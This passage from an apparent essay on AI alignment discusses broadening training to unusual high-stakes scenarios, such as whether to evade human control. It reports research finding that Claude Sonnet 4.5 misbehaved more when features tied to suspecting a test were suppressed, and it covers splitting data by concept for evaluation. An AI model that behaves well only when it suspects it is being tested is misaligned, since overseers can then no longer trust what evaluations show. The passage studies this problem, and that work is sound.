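Developers could also add more unusual cases to training. One proposal is to generate scenarios, with widely varied details, about high-stakes decisions that future systems might face, such as whether to evade human control or how to think about their own goals. The alternative is to train a model on small everyday tasks and hope that its good behaviour extends to very different decisions. The CoinRun agents trained with the coin moved in 2% of levels are a modest precedent for adding unusual cases.

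Broader training helps with the concepts that developers think of, but those concepts can then no longer be used to test generalization to new ones. It may also teach a model what tests look like. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that internal features related to fake or suspicious content became more prominent during Claude Sonnet 4.5's alignment training. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more and was less likely to mention being tested. Some of its good behaviour apparently depended on suspecting a test.

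Safety may also need denser coverage than competence does. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in many cases within a standard class of linear control problems, the best controller can change more sharply from one task to the next when it has to be safe than when it only has to do the task. If language-model agents are similar, examples spaced closely enough to teach a skill could still be too far apart to teach its safe use. However, these control problems are very different from tasks involving hospital records, so the result is a reason for caution about broadening rather than an argument against it.

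A developer could combine broader training with caution by splitting the data by concept, much as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to split requirements. The developer would train the assistant on some invented concepts, rewarding it for noticing when the rules don't settle a case and asking, and the evaluator would test it on others. The assistant might simply learn to ask about anything futuristic, so the test would need futuristic cases with a settled answer, like the implant log with labelled entries, and ordinary-looking cases without one, like a shared log that arrives as an ordinary PDF under one patient's name and first mentions the second person on page 40.
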